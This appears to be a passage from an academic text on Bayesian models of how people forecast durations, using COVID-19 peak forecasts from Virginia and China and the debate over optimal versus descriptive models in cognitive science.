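Orr's second study used the same 401 forecasts to test whether people responded to the case counts. The tournament page linked to the state's daily figures. Orr averaged all the forecasts made on each day and fitted a smooth polynomial curve to the averages, then fitted another to the seven-day average of cases. The slopes of the two curves show when each series was rising or falling, and how fast. An algorithm also detected abrupt changes in the case series on three dates.

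After the second date, the two series moved in opposite directions for a long time. Predicted durations fell fastest while cases were growing fastest, and began to rise again only when case growth slowed.

Orr suggests that people understood something about how epidemics work. While cases grow slowly, the wave might come late or not at all. Fast growth means the virus may soon run out of people to infect, which brings the peak forward. If growth then slows, the peak may be further off than it seemed.

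The model has no term for any of this. Its only inputs are the prior and the elapsed time, so for a given elapsed time it makes the same forecast whether cases are doubling or flat. The result about drift shows the problem more clearly than Orr does. If the prior is fixed and only elapsed time changes, a forecast can stay the same or move later, but it cannot move earlier. The group's forecasts moved earlier for a good part of the period, so something other than elapsed time must have changed. This is stronger evidence that the model is incomplete than anything in the first study.

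The average may have fallen without anyone changing their opinion, because the curve averages whoever forecast on a given day. Suppose one person always says 40 days and another always says 60. If the second makes three of the four forecasts on one day and the first makes three of the four on a later day, the average falls from 55 to 45. A few very active people supplied most of the forecasts, so such shifts could be large. The third round, with its new window of dates, also opened on 24 December, roughly when the average turned downwards. Following the same individuals across that date would show how much of the fall came from changes of opinion.

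If people did change their minds, the case counts could explain it, but so could changes in the University of Virginia model projections that the health department published throughout the wave.

| Published | When the model expected the peak | Days after 29 November |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December | February, if the previous winter repeated itself | 64–91 |
| 17 December | Early March | 92 or more |
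| 24 December | Late January | About 60 |
| 7 January | Second half of January | 48–63 |
| 14 January | Around 23 January | 55 |

The first projection, in the Virginia Department of Health's *UVA COVID-19 Model Weekly Update* (2021), came before the modellers had added an Omicron scenario, which the later rows include. In the week between the second report and the Virginia Department of Health's *UVA COVID-19 Modeling Weekly Update* (2021), the expected peak moved forward by about a month. The two January reports, the Virginia Department of Health's *UVA COVID-19 Model Weekly Update* (2022) and *UVA COVID 19 Model Weekly Report* (2022), still put the peak in the second half of January. Someone who read these reports without looking at case counts could have shortened their forecast at about the right time.

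On 30 December, South Africa lifted its night-time curfew and its government said the country had probably passed its Omicron peak, which raised hopes of shorter waves elsewhere, as McGregor (2021) reported in *Fortune*. Within the same few weeks, then, local cases, official projections and foreign news all gave people reason to expect an earlier peak. Two smoothed curves over a month and a half have only a few bends between them, so almost any series that rose or fell steadily in that period would appear related to the forecasts. Orr did not control for the passage of time, which would have been a first step towards separating these influences.

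The case counts are less able to explain the rise at the end. In a simple epidemic, growth slows as the virus runs short of people to infect, and reaches zero at the peak. Slowing growth in January was a sign that the peak was near, so a forecaster who understood this had little reason to predict a later one. Some may have distrusted the figures, since the department had warned on 7 January that overwhelmed testing could make case rates a less reliable guide. But the first study treats the late rise as a response to the closing horizon, and a fixed prior also produces it without any outside information. The same forecasts cannot count as separate evidence for each of these explanations.

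Other evidence better supports the general idea that Metaculus forecasters watch surveillance data. In the mpox study, the most probable value in a person's forecast was associated with the last value observed. The most common theme in forecasters' comments was taking cues from epidemiology and surveillance, although the researchers did not formally analyse the comments. Caves would probably have expected this. He argued that watching an event as it progresses is usually more useful than refining the prior, because current information is more relevant to what happens next.

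It is still unclear how people used the Virginia counts, because all 401 forecasts concern one wave with one peak. Cases grew quickly in that wave while the officially projected peak moved earlier, so forecasters could have been following either the cases or the projections. A wave in which cases accelerated while the projected peak moved later would help to show which they followed.

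## Adding outside data to the model

Forecasts of the Omicron peak in Virginia moved earlier while cases were growing fastest. A model whose only inputs are a prior and the elapsed time can't produce this shift, and Orr does not propose a way to add the case counts. A modeller could add them in at least four ways: by including a likelihood for the data, giving the forecaster a causal model of the process, letting surprising data reduce the weight given to the past, or assuming that the forecaster extends the recent curve.

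### A likelihood for the data

The smallest change is one more factor in Bayes' rule:

P(t_total | t, data) ∝ P(t_total) × P(t | t_total) × P(data | t, t_total)

The new factor is the probability of the data for each possible total, given that the event has lasted until t. Suppose someone who has followed an epidemic from the start thinks it is equally likely to peak on day 45 or day 75, so the mean forecast is day 60. They also think cases will double in a given week with probability 0.6 if the peak will be early and 0.2 if it will be late. If cases do double that week, the probability of the early peak rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the mean forecast moves to day 52.5.

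| Peak | Prior | Probability of doubling | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 45 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Day 75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The mean forecast is now 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 75, or day 52.5. If cases had not doubled, it would have moved to day 65. Unlike elapsed time, data can move the forecast earlier as well as later. As in the train example, the average forecast over the possible outcomes stays the same, at day 60, because the probability of a doubling was 0.4 and 0.4 × 52.5 + 0.6 × 65 = 60.

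The modeller also has to decide what counts as a new piece of data. If a second week of doubling is independent of the first, given the date of the peak, the forecast falls to day 48. Seven-day averages for consecutive days share six days of counts, so someone who treated each average as new evidence would count the same data repeatedly, like the observer who counts every look at a street protest.

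### A causal model of the process

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 were assumptions. A forecaster who understands how a disease spreads could work out such numbers and also deal with data unlike any seen before. The simplest causal model is logistic growth, in which the number of people infected so far, N, rises each day by about r × N × (1 − N/K), where r is the initial daily growth rate and K is the number who will eventually be infected.

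1. At first N is tiny compared with K, so the last factor is close to 1 and cases grow at the rate r.
2. As N rises, fewer people are left to infect and growth slows. New cases per day are highest when N reaches half of K.
3. Starting from one case, this turning point comes after ln(K − 1)/r days.

If K is 10,000, the logarithm is 9.21, so the turning point comes at about 92 days with a growth rate of 0.1 and 46 days with a rate of 0.2. The final size matters much less. With a rate of 0.2, an epidemic ten times as large reaches its turning point only about 12 days later.

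The forecast also depends on why the data changed. Suppose 400 people have been infected, and growth has slowed from 20% a day to 10%. If the disease can reach only about 800 people, half have already been infected and the peak is today. If it can reach 10,000, and growth slowed because people began staying at home, the peak is still about a month away. Orr suggests that forecasters may take slowing growth as a sign that the peak will come later, which makes sense under the second explanation but not the first.

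There is good evidence that people use causal models in some domains. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Prediction From Minimal Experience* that people can predict the path of a falling object accurately, as if they were simulating it with appropriate physical laws. But people have much more experience with falling objects than with epidemics. The Virginia forecasts are consistent with a causal model of this kind, but also with several other explanations.

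### Noticing that something has changed

A surge in cases may mean that a new variant has arrived, in which case last month's counts are a poor guide to next month's. A forecaster who allows for such changes has to judge whether a surprising count is a chance fluctuation or the start of a real change.

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested how well people make this judgement. A computer drew ten balls, one at a time, from an urn with mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. After each draw, the 40 participants gave the probability that the switch had happened. They always knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix of colours in each urn. The main colour made up between 60% and 90% of the balls.

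The right answer depends heavily on those two numbers. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If the urns are 60% one colour and the chance of a switch is 5%, the probability that the switch has happened is 17%. If the urns are 90% one colour and the chance of a switch is 20%, it is 96%. (Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, use this example but give the second figure as 92%, which is the answer for a 10% chance of a switch.)

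Participants adjusted to these differences, but not enough. Massey and Wu fitted a version of Bayes' rule that allowed for people misjudging both the strength of the evidence from a ball and the chance of a switch. In the clearest condition, a blue ball should have multiplied the odds of a switch by 9, but people behaved as if the factor were about 5.6. In the noisiest condition, they behaved as if a factor of 1.5 were about 2.1. They also treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as 10%.

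Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people attend mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. The pattern resembles the over-reaction to weak evidence and under-reaction to strong evidence in simpler tasks. The effect is relative, since participants' median answers moved too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. Practice helps only modestly. Li and colleagues gave 240 students 20 rounds each with a single pair of numbers. Over the whole experiment, 43 of 48 pairwise comparisons between conditions showed system neglect, and 40 of 48 still did in the last four rounds.

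A forecaster who suspects a change should also give older data less weight. Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An approximately Bayesian delta-rule model explains the dynamics of belief updating*, found that the influence of a new outcome depended on how wrong the prediction had been and on how many similar outcomes the person had already seen. A simplified Bayesian rule reproduced this behaviour. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives a version of the rule:

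new prediction = old prediction + α × (outcome − old prediction)

α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Ω (omega) is the probability that a change has just happened, τ (tau) reflects how unsure the forecaster already was, and α (alpha) is the resulting weight on the new outcome. Suppose a clinic expects 150 patients a day, with a standard deviation of 10. Each day there is a one-in-ten chance that demand has jumped to a new level, which could produce any number of patients from 0 to 300. If τ is 0.1, the rule gives the following forecasts.

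| Patients who came | Probability of a change | Weight on the new figure | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 151 |
| 180 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 165 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 200 |

With a fixed weight of 0.11, the clinic would forecast only about 156 after a day with 200 patients.

People differ in how readily they infer a change. In *Prediction and Change Detection*, Steyvers and Brown found that some people detect too many changes, which makes their predictions too variable. According to *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning*, people tend to assume that abrupt changes occur even when conditions are stable. But they can adapt to the kind of change they expect. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2025) had people predict the direction of beams from a star. When the average direction sometimes jumped, people gave much more weight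 to large errors than to small ones. When it drifted a little each time, they weighted errors of different sizes more evenly.

None of these tasks involves predicting when something will end, so change detection needs another component to produce a date. Suppose a disease will infect 10,000 people and has infected 100 so far. Cases have grown at a daily rate of 0.1 for ten days and 0.2 on the eleventh. A forecaster who averages all 11 rates and applies the logistic model expects the peak in 42 days. One who concludes that a new variant has taken over uses only the latest rate and expects it in 23. Change detection therefore predicts that forecasts will jump after surprising figures and otherwise change only slightly.

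### Extending the recent curve

Someone can also forecast a series of numbers without any idea of what produces it. Function learning is psychologists' term for learning from examples how one quantity depends on another and applying the pattern to new values. For an epidemic, the two quantities are the date and the number of new cases.

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning from data. In rule-based learning, the forecaster assumes that the curve has a certain shape, such as a bell, and uses the data to estimate its height and width. In similarity-based learning, the forecaster assumes only that days close together have similar numbers of cases. Lu and colleagues model similarity-based learning with a Gaussian process on the logarithm of the case count. The correlation between the values on two days that are d days apart is exp(−d²/2λ²), where λ sets how quickly the correlation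 fades. Far from any data, the forecast returns to a default of almost no cases.

The two methods can give very different end dates. Suppose new cases halve every week, and that forecasters consider an epidemic over once they expect only two new cases a day. One forecaster assumes that the halving will continue. The other uses only the latest count, and multiplies its logarithm by the correlation above, with a λ of 20 days. (The full model uses all the past counts and gives older ones less weight.)

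| Day of forecast | New cases that day | End date if halving continues | End date from similarity to the latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | Day 63 | Day 43 |
| 21 | 128 | Day 63 | Day 60 |
| 42 | 16 | Day 63 | Day 75 |

The second forecaster keeps predicting a later end to the epidemic even though cases are falling steadily. The time the forecast takes to reach two cases depends on the latest count but not on the decline that led to it.

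In *How do people predict a random walk?*, Spicer, Zhu and colleagues study series that have no pattern to extend, because each value is a random step from the one before. If steps up and down are equally likely and equally large, the best forecast is the latest value. Someone who expects the last step to repeat will make errors about 41% larger, and will change the forecast from day to day by more than twice as much as the series moves. People's forecasts depart from the best strategy, so these series are useful for comparing models of how people forecast.

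Extrapolation alone may not produce a date. With a random walk, for example, the best forecast is the same for every future day, so it never reaches zero. To forecast when an epidemic will end, the modeller has to add a belief that cases will eventually fall, as Lu and colleagues did with their default.

### What people in China predicted in 2020

Lu and colleagues compared several of these explanations during the first wave of COVID-19 in China. Between 6 February and 16 March 2020, they asked volunteers each evening how many days it would take for daily new cases in the country to reach zero. Each person took part for up to 14 days. The researchers supplied no case figures, so people had to rely on what they had seen in the news. Excluding inconsistent answers left 5,539 daily forecasts from 418 people.

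The daily average forecast ranged from 24 to 42 days. Local new cases first reached zero on 18 March, and the daily averages were 12.5 days too long overall. People shortened their forecasts as the weeks passed, but too slowly, so the implied end date kept moving later. Lu and colleagues call this the "postpone-again bias".

People were evidently following the news. Of seven published statistics, including total cases, deaths and recoveries, the previous day's new cases best predicted the forecasts, and higher counts went with longer forecasts. Forecasts and new cases were both falling, so the link might have come from the shared trend. To check this, the researchers tried the current day's count, which had almost the same trend but which nobody had seen yet. It predicted the forecasts less well than the previous day's.

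The researchers then fitted four models to the daily averages.

| Model | What the forecaster is assumed to use | How it compared with the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Duration prior | A prior for the length of epidemics, and the elapsed time | Missed the ups and downs linked to case counts |
| Epidemiologist | A simulation of infection, recovery and quarantine | Settled on an end date while people kept postponing it |
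| Rule-based learning | A bell-shaped curve fitted to new cases | Gave forecasts that were too short when cases levelled off in late February |
| Similarity-based learning | Past new cases, with recent days counting most | Fitted best throughout |

The duration-prior model resembled the one in earlier sections, with a still-going likelihood and the median as its response rule. The researchers compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The similarity-based model received more than 99.9% of the weight. It also did best when they fitted each model to some of the days and used it to predict the rest. Lu and colleagues conclude that people with little experience of an event forecast it by generalising patterns in recent history.

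The comparison shows clearly that elapsed time and a prior are not enough to explain people's forecasts. It is weaker evidence that people had no prior at all, because none of the four models combined a prior for durations with the case counts. It also doesn't rule out simpler causal beliefs. Someone who could never run a simulation like the epidemiologist model, which was adapted from one published in *Science*, might still believe that fast-spreading epidemics end sooner.

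The fits also describe an average that may not resemble many participants. Forecasts fell over the two weeks for 67% of people and rose for the other 33%. People who reported more depression, anxiety and stress shortened their forecasts more slowly, and none of the four models includes this influence.

In China, forecasts were longer when there were more new cases, whereas in Virginia they became shorter while cases were rising fastest. The two results are compatible because the questions were different. The Chinese participants were predicting the end of a wave that was mostly already declining, and a higher count has further to fall. The Virginia forecasters were predicting a peak, which faster growth can bring forward. A causal model can handle both questions. The similarity-based model has more difficulty with a peak, because in that model counts drift back towards zero from wherever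 they are, so it tends to put the peak near the latest data.

### Changing the data while elapsed time stays the same

In a real epidemic, the date and the case counts change together. Lu and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 63 new participants, who read about an unknown object that moved a certain distance each day and would eventually stop. The participants watched for 16 days and then, on each of the next 40 days, predicted how many more days the object would travel.

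For one group, the distances were the daily new cases from the Chinese epidemic. The other group saw the same numbers for the first 16 days, then a long plateau. The two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly on the first day of prediction, then diverged as the distances did. Elapsed time was identical in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. The similarity-based model, with one set of parameters for both groups, again fitted best. The survey result is therefore unlikely to have depended on beliefs about disease or on one particular series of numbers.

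A further experiment gave 86 people a prior by first showing them a chart of how long 100 similar objects had travelled. In one version the average was 43 days, and in the other every duration was 50 days longer. Half of the people who saw each version were then shown the epidemic numbers, and the other half were shown the plateau.

On the first day, people who had seen the longer durations made longer forecasts. Later, forecasts diverged between groups with the same prior but different distances, and tended to converge between groups with different priors but the same distances. An extra likelihood term would produce this general pattern, because the prior matters less as data accumulate. The result also limits the survey's conclusion, since people who know how long similar events last do use that knowledge together with the recent figures. Lu and colleagues did not model how people combine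 the two and left that to later research.

### What each addition assumes

Every new term adds an assumption about what the forecaster saw and believed. In the example with peaks on day 45 or 75, the forecast of 52.5 requires that the person noticed the doubling and gave it a probability of 0.6 if the peak was on day 45 and 0.2 if it was on day 75. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the same news would move the forecast only to about day 56. A person who missed the news would stay at day 60. Someone who never looked at the cases, but had always thought day 45 three times as likely as day 75, would also say 52.5. A change in the new term can therefore be offset by a change in the prior, just as changes in the older parts of the model can offset one another.

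The other additions need different assumptions. A causal model needs the forecaster's beliefs about how the disease spreads and how many people it can reach. Change detection needs a belief about how often conditions change, and Nassar and colleagues found that this belief helped explain differences between people. Extrapolation needs a rule for how quickly old data lose their influence. In the survey from China, the researchers used the same series of daily averages to estimate all four adjustable parameters of the similarity-based model and all five of the rule-based model.

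Modellers can easily assume that forecasters had information they didn't have. Lu and colleagues avoided this by using only figures up to the previous day, because China published its counts a day late. Orr fitted one smooth curve to all the Virginia case counts, so its slope in December depends partly on counts from January, which nobody could have seen yet. To model what a person knew on 20 December, the researcher needs the numbers as published by that date, without later corrections.

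Researchers can measure some of these assumptions. A forecasting website could record which charts a person opened before each forecast. Researchers could also ask people directly how likely cases are to double in a week if the peak is two weeks away, and if it is six weeks away. Ideally, they would put these questions to a separate group, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did with the reigns of pharaohs.

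### An experiment to separate the explanations

Suppose participants read about an invented disease and predict on day 28 when new cases will peak. In a record of past outbreaks, half peaked on day 45 and half on day 75. One group learns only that cases are still rising. Both dates remain possible, so this group's mean forecast should be about day 60 if people use the record. The other groups also see daily counts, which have doubled every week from one case to about 16.

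The researcher then changes one thing at a time, always asking on day 28.

| What the researcher changes | Who should respond | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows that cases doubled in week four before 60% of early peaks and 20% of late ones, or the reverse | Someone who uses a likelihood for the data | Day 52.5, or day 67.5 for the reverse |
| The disease can infect 1,000 people, or 10,000 | Someone with a causal model | Day 69 or day 92 |
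| Conditions almost never change suddenly, or often do | Someone who looks for changes | An unexpected latest count has little influence, or a great deal |
| The counts level off, or keep rising, although the record says that neither is informative | Someone who extends the curve | An earlier peak if the counts level off |

The causal forecasts assume logistic growth at a daily rate of 0.1, or about one doubling a week. The curves for populations of 1,000 and 10,000 people are still almost identical on day 28, so the researcher can show both groups the same numbers. To test for sudden changes, the researcher has to make the latest count surprising, for example 40 cases instead of 16, and show both groups the same count.

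Levelling counts would also affect someone with a causal model, so for that test the researcher could replace the disease with an unknown moving object, as Lu and colleagues did, to leave participants with no theory of why the numbers change. A weak response to the instructions about sudden changes would be hard to interpret, because the urn experiments show that people neglect such information even when they are looking for changes. The two instructions should therefore differ greatly, for example one change in a thousand days against one in five.

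Each participant should make forecasts for several outbreaks under different conditions, because group averages could hide a mix of people who use a causal model and people who extend the curve.

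## Judging what a good or bad fit shows

A close match between a Bayesian model and people's forecasts can support the claim that people forecast about as well as anybody could, or only the claim that they combine their beliefs by Bayes' rule, whether or not those beliefs are right. In 2017 Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers illustrated the difference with three gamblers who all obey Bayes' rule. One has the wrong prior and another has the wrong likelihood, and both lose money to the third, who has both right.

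In the train example, trips take 30, 50 or 100 minutes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A friend calls at a random moment to say that the train left 20 minutes ago. The gamblers can trade a ticket that pays $100 if the trip takes 100 minutes.

| Gambler | Prior | Likelihood | Probability of a 100-minute trip | What the ticket seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Random encounter | 0.14 | $14 |
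| Wrong prior | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | Random encounter | 0.39 | $39 |
| Wrong likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Still going | 0.30 | $30 |

The other two gamblers apply Bayes' rule correctly. But if the first gambler sells each of them a ticket for $25, both think they have a bargain, and each loses about $11 on average.

### Optimal and descriptive models

An optimal model describes the first gambler. Its prior and likelihood must be justified by facts about the world or the task, such as box-office records or how the moment of observation was chosen. If people's forecasts differ from the model's, either people are forecasting less well than they could or the researcher has set the wrong standard.

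A descriptive model can fit any of the three gamblers. The researcher infers the prior and likelihood from people's answers, without claiming that either is right. A good fit doesn't show how well people forecast, because the model would fit the losing gamblers as closely as the winner. A bad fit means that no combination of prior and likelihood the researcher allowed can produce the answers.

The 2006 model could serve as a standard for judging people's forecasts about films and life spans, because the prior came from records, but it only described their forecasts of time on hold.

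Tauber and colleagues recommend letting the data determine the model, without asking whether it is optimal. Michael Frank, in *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling*, calls their claim provocative. Their approach avoids the old puzzle of how optimal models of the mind can be right when there is so much evidence of poor reasoning. But it also gives up a possible explanation of why people forecast as they do, because if their forecasts match the best solution to a problem, that may be the reason. A prior inferred from people's answers shows what they seem to believe, but doesn't explain why they believe it.

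### Does the mathematics outrun the psychology?

Jones and Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment* (2011), say that Bayesian modelling has grown largely because the mathematics has advanced. They object that much of the research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without the mental processes that produce it. They compare this to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied behaviour without appeal to mental mechanisms.

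Ulrike Hahn's *The Bayesian boom* (2014) picks out the main criticisms of Bayesian models. Critics say that researchers often measure neither the environment nor the mental process, so little constrains the models. They also call Bayes' rule trivial, a kind of vote counting, because in logarithms it only adds two scores for each possible answer, one from the prior and one from the likelihood. Many Bayesian models, they add, repeat ideas that psychologists had already proposed as mechanisms.

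The complaint about measurement does not apply to most of the 2006 experiment, which used records of thousands of films and politicians. It applies more strongly to Orr's study of the Omicron wave, which had neither a table of past waves nor evidence of how forecasters reached their answers. The objection that Bayes' rule is simple seems weaker, because the substance of a forecasting model is in its prior and likelihood. For example, the claim that people expect reigns and film takings to vary in different ways is about psychology and could have turned out false.

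In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues suspect that the fundamentalists whom Jones and Love criticise do not exist. Griffiths and his colleagues treat the best solution as a starting point for finding mechanisms that approximate it. In one such mechanism, people store past examples and recall those most similar to the present case, much like the cook who recalls a handful of cakes. Even if psychologists knew the mechanism, they could use the Bayesian model to explain why the mind uses that one.

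Hahn also denies that the models merely repeat older theories. Before Oaksford and Chater's 1994 work, research on logical reasoning had produced a collection of qualitative effects. Since then, researchers, including those with rival theories, have often tested detailed numerical predictions.

### Can a free choice of assumptions make anything look optimal?

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that theorists can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities until almost any behaviour looks optimal. A utility function scores how good each outcome is, so it is a loss function with the sign reversed.

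One of their examples is a 2002 Bayesian model of how people judge speed. People tend to see a moving object as slower when it has little contrast with its background, as in fog. The model explained this by a prior that favours slow movement, which has more influence when the view is poor. The model's developers said they had no direct evidence for that prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast. Two modellers replied that if their own data showed this, a prior that rose again at high speeds would fit it.

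Another example concerns utilities. Goalkeepers save the most penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always jump early. Researchers suggested that jumping early was optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal if they haven't jumped. This may well be true, but if goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called that optimal too, because it maximises saves.

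The third example is the reasoning task that Oaksford and Chater reinterpreted. People see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. They should turn over the A and the 7, since only an A with something other than a 2 can break the rule. Many choose the 2 and few choose the 7. Oaksford and Chater showed that the A and the 2 are the most informative cards if As and 2s are rare. But the model was also fitted to 65 experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from such a rule, and there the things named in the rule had to be assumed fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the rule as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion in the other experiments.

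Researchers have similar freedom when they model forecasts of film takings, even if the prior comes from records. With the 2006 prior, the best forecast can be 1.5, 2.4 or 2.65 times the current takings, depending on the likelihood and response rule. A researcher who chose the likelihood and response rule after seeing the answers could therefore describe forecasters as optimal if they used any of these three multiples.

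Griffiths and colleagues answer that only specific models can be false, not a framework for building them. No single experiment can refute the theory of evolution either, and scientists judge such frameworks by whether they keep producing useful models. Griffiths and colleagues concede that Bayesian models can have many adjustable parts but deny that other models have fewer. Someone who builds a neural network chooses its architecture, learning rule, starting state and training examples. A Bayesian modeller at least has to state the prior openly.

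Hahn distinguishes flexible models from vague ones. A vague model's predictions are unclear, whereas a flexible model makes different predictions under different settings, each definite enough to test. Some Bayesian models have no adjustable settings. In the experiments with bags of poker chips, for example, the task fixed both the prior and the likelihood, so Bayes' rule gave one right answer, and people's answers differed from it.

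Griffiths and colleagues also concede that claiming people perform optimally requires strong constraints on the model's assumptions. They cite the 2006 priors, which were taken from records, as an example. They also deny that "even the most fervent Bayesian believes" that people are optimal in general. These concessions narrow the dispute. Modellers can answer Bowers and Davis if they fix their assumptions in advance. If they adjust the assumptions afterwards, they should report that their model is descriptive.

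### A simple rival for life spans

Bowers and Davis also complain that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with simpler ones. They suggest how students could have answered the 2006 question about life spans without Bayes' rule. The students might have known that life expectancy is about 75 and given roughly that answer for men of 18, 39 and 61. For men of 83 and 96, they would have had to add some years to the man's age. Bowers and Davis do not say how many, but adding six gives the following forecasts.

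| Current age | Bayesian model | 75, or age plus six if older than 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 71 | 75 |
| 39 | 72 | 75 |
| 61 | 77 | 75 |
| 83 | 91 | 89 |
| 96 | 101 | 102 |

The predictions of the rule and the Bayesian model never differ by more than four years in the experiment, so it could hardly have told them apart. A question about a 74-year-old man could have done so, because the rule predicts 75 and the Bayesian model about 84. Someone defending the rule might then assume that people start adding years at 65, so free choice of assumptions is a problem for simple rules too.

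Griffiths and colleagues reply that a Bayesian model and a model of mental steps can both be right, because they explain behaviour at different levels. They also point to studies that did compare Bayesian models with rivals, including one in which Lewandowsky and colleagues tested the model of a forecaster with two memories.

The reply is fair for a researcher who uses the model only to state the best solution. But Griffiths and Tenenbaum also presented their results as evidence against heuristics that are insensitive to prior knowledge, which is a claim about how people think. The results do count against such heuristics, but not against the rule in the table, because a person who uses that rule already knows how long people usually live.

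### Tasks and decision rules chosen afterwards

Marcus and Davis argued in 2013 that researchers can favour a Bayesian model by their choice of task. In one study, people judged whether a tower of blocks would fall, and their answers fitted a model in which people apply Newton's laws to slightly inaccurate estimates of the blocks' positions. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which depends on the same physics. The model predicted that people would always be right, but children and many adults make errors such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the middle.

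For everyday prediction, they contrast the 2006 experiment with studies in which people let arbitrary numbers influence their estimates or underestimated exponential growth. The second error is a concern for forecasts of an epidemic, which grows roughly exponentially at first. A researcher who asks only about cakes and life spans could therefore get too favourable a picture of how people forecast.

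They also charge that researchers choose parts of the model after the fact, including the response rule, which they call the decision rule. Their main example is a word game by Frank and Goodman, in which a listener sees three objects and bets on which one a speaker means by "blue". Two of the objects are blue, and one of these is the only circle.

The model assumes that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are. "Circle" picks out one object and "blue" picks out two, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. With this assumption, the model fitted people's bets very well. Marcus and Davis think it more natural to assume that speakers always choose the most specific word. A listener who hears "blue" should then bet everything on the other blue object, and a model built on that assumption fits much worse.

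Their objections to the likelihood in the poem and film questions are of the same kind, because the forecasts that looked optimal in 2006 no longer look optimal under assumptions they consider more realistic.

In reply to these criticisms, Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Relevant and Robust* that studies based on the theory behind the word game had all used the same kind of decision rule. Marcus and Davis concede this in *Still searching for principles*, but maintain that modellers have no general principle for choosing a rule. Griffiths and Tenenbaum use the median, while others use the most probable answer or a random draw. Two studies of how people predict a bouncing ball used different rules, and one of the studies tuned four parameters to fit the data.

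Goodman and colleagues also wrote that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", meaning that an answer is optimal only under stated assumptions, and other assumptions may be reasonable too. Marcus and Davis consider this an evasion, because a general claim of optimality means little if each paper uses the word differently. The two positions are closer than they look. A modeller can fairly claim that forecasts are optimal for someone who comes across a film at random and wants the smallest average error. The broader claim that everyday judgements are optimal needs evidence that people are in that position and have that aim.

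Frank (2013), who co-wrote the 2015 reply, observed that modellers differ widely in their attitudes to optimality claims and that many had changed their minds as research turned to mental processes.

### Adding the cost of thinking

Some modellers still treat judgement as optimal but have changed the problem they assume people are solving. In resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths set out in 2020, modellers work out how best to solve a problem with limited time, memory and computing power. Anderson's third step was to assume as little as possible about such limits, whereas resource-rational analysis makes them part of the problem. The best procedure is then the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses.

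The standard example is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to the number a person started from. Lieder and colleagues explain it as a search that stops early. The person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers changes to the estimate, usually keeping those that make it more plausible. Each step takes time but on average brings the estimate closer to what the person's knowledge supports. The gains shrink as the estimate improves, so eventually another step is not worth the time.

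To see the effect in a simplified version, suppose a traveller's knowledge of a train line would support a forecast of 50 minutes if fully used, but the first number that comes to mind is 30, the length of a daily commute. The traveller adjusts the forecast in steps, each closing a fifth of the remaining gap, which starts at 20 minutes. The traveller stops when the next step would reduce the error too little to justify the effort.

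| Cost of a step, in minutes of error | Steps taken | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 42 minutes |
| 1 | 7 | 46 minutes |
| 0.25 | 13 | 49 minutes |

An answer of 46 minutes is too low by the ordinary standard, but it is the best answer for a traveller who minds each step as much as a minute of error. If a researcher pays four times as much for accuracy, each step matters a quarter as much relative to a minute of error, and the model predicts that the forecast will rise to 49.

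Payment reduces anchoring when people come up with the anchor themselves but not when the experimenter supplies it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) reports in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that the full model reproduces this difference, which the simplified version above does not explain.

One objection is that researchers can choose their assumptions about mental effort as freely as they choose priors. An answer of 46 minutes could also come from someone who thinks without effort but believes that such trips are shorter. A single answer can't distinguish these explanations, but changing the payment could, because the person who thinks without effort would still say 46. According to Fleig-Goldstein, Anderson kept assumptions about resources to a minimum because nobody can observe resources directly and such assumptions would give the theorist too much freedom.

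In a study of how people sort objects into categories, the philosopher Thomas Icard simulated learners who tracked different numbers of possible groupings. Those who tracked ten did better than those who tracked one, but people behaved more like those who tracked one. Icard suggested that extra groupings are not worth the effort. Tracking a second grouping gained only 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction, so people would not bother if the effort outweighed that small gain. This explanation was bound to fit, because Icard worked out how much effort tracking must take from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

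Fleig-Goldstein's safeguard is to add the inferred cost to the theory and see whether it improves predictions elsewhere. Nobody has yet done this for Icard's costs. The safeguard follows the example of astronomy, where unexplained movements of Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers could then look for the planet through a telescope, and psychologists need an equivalent check.

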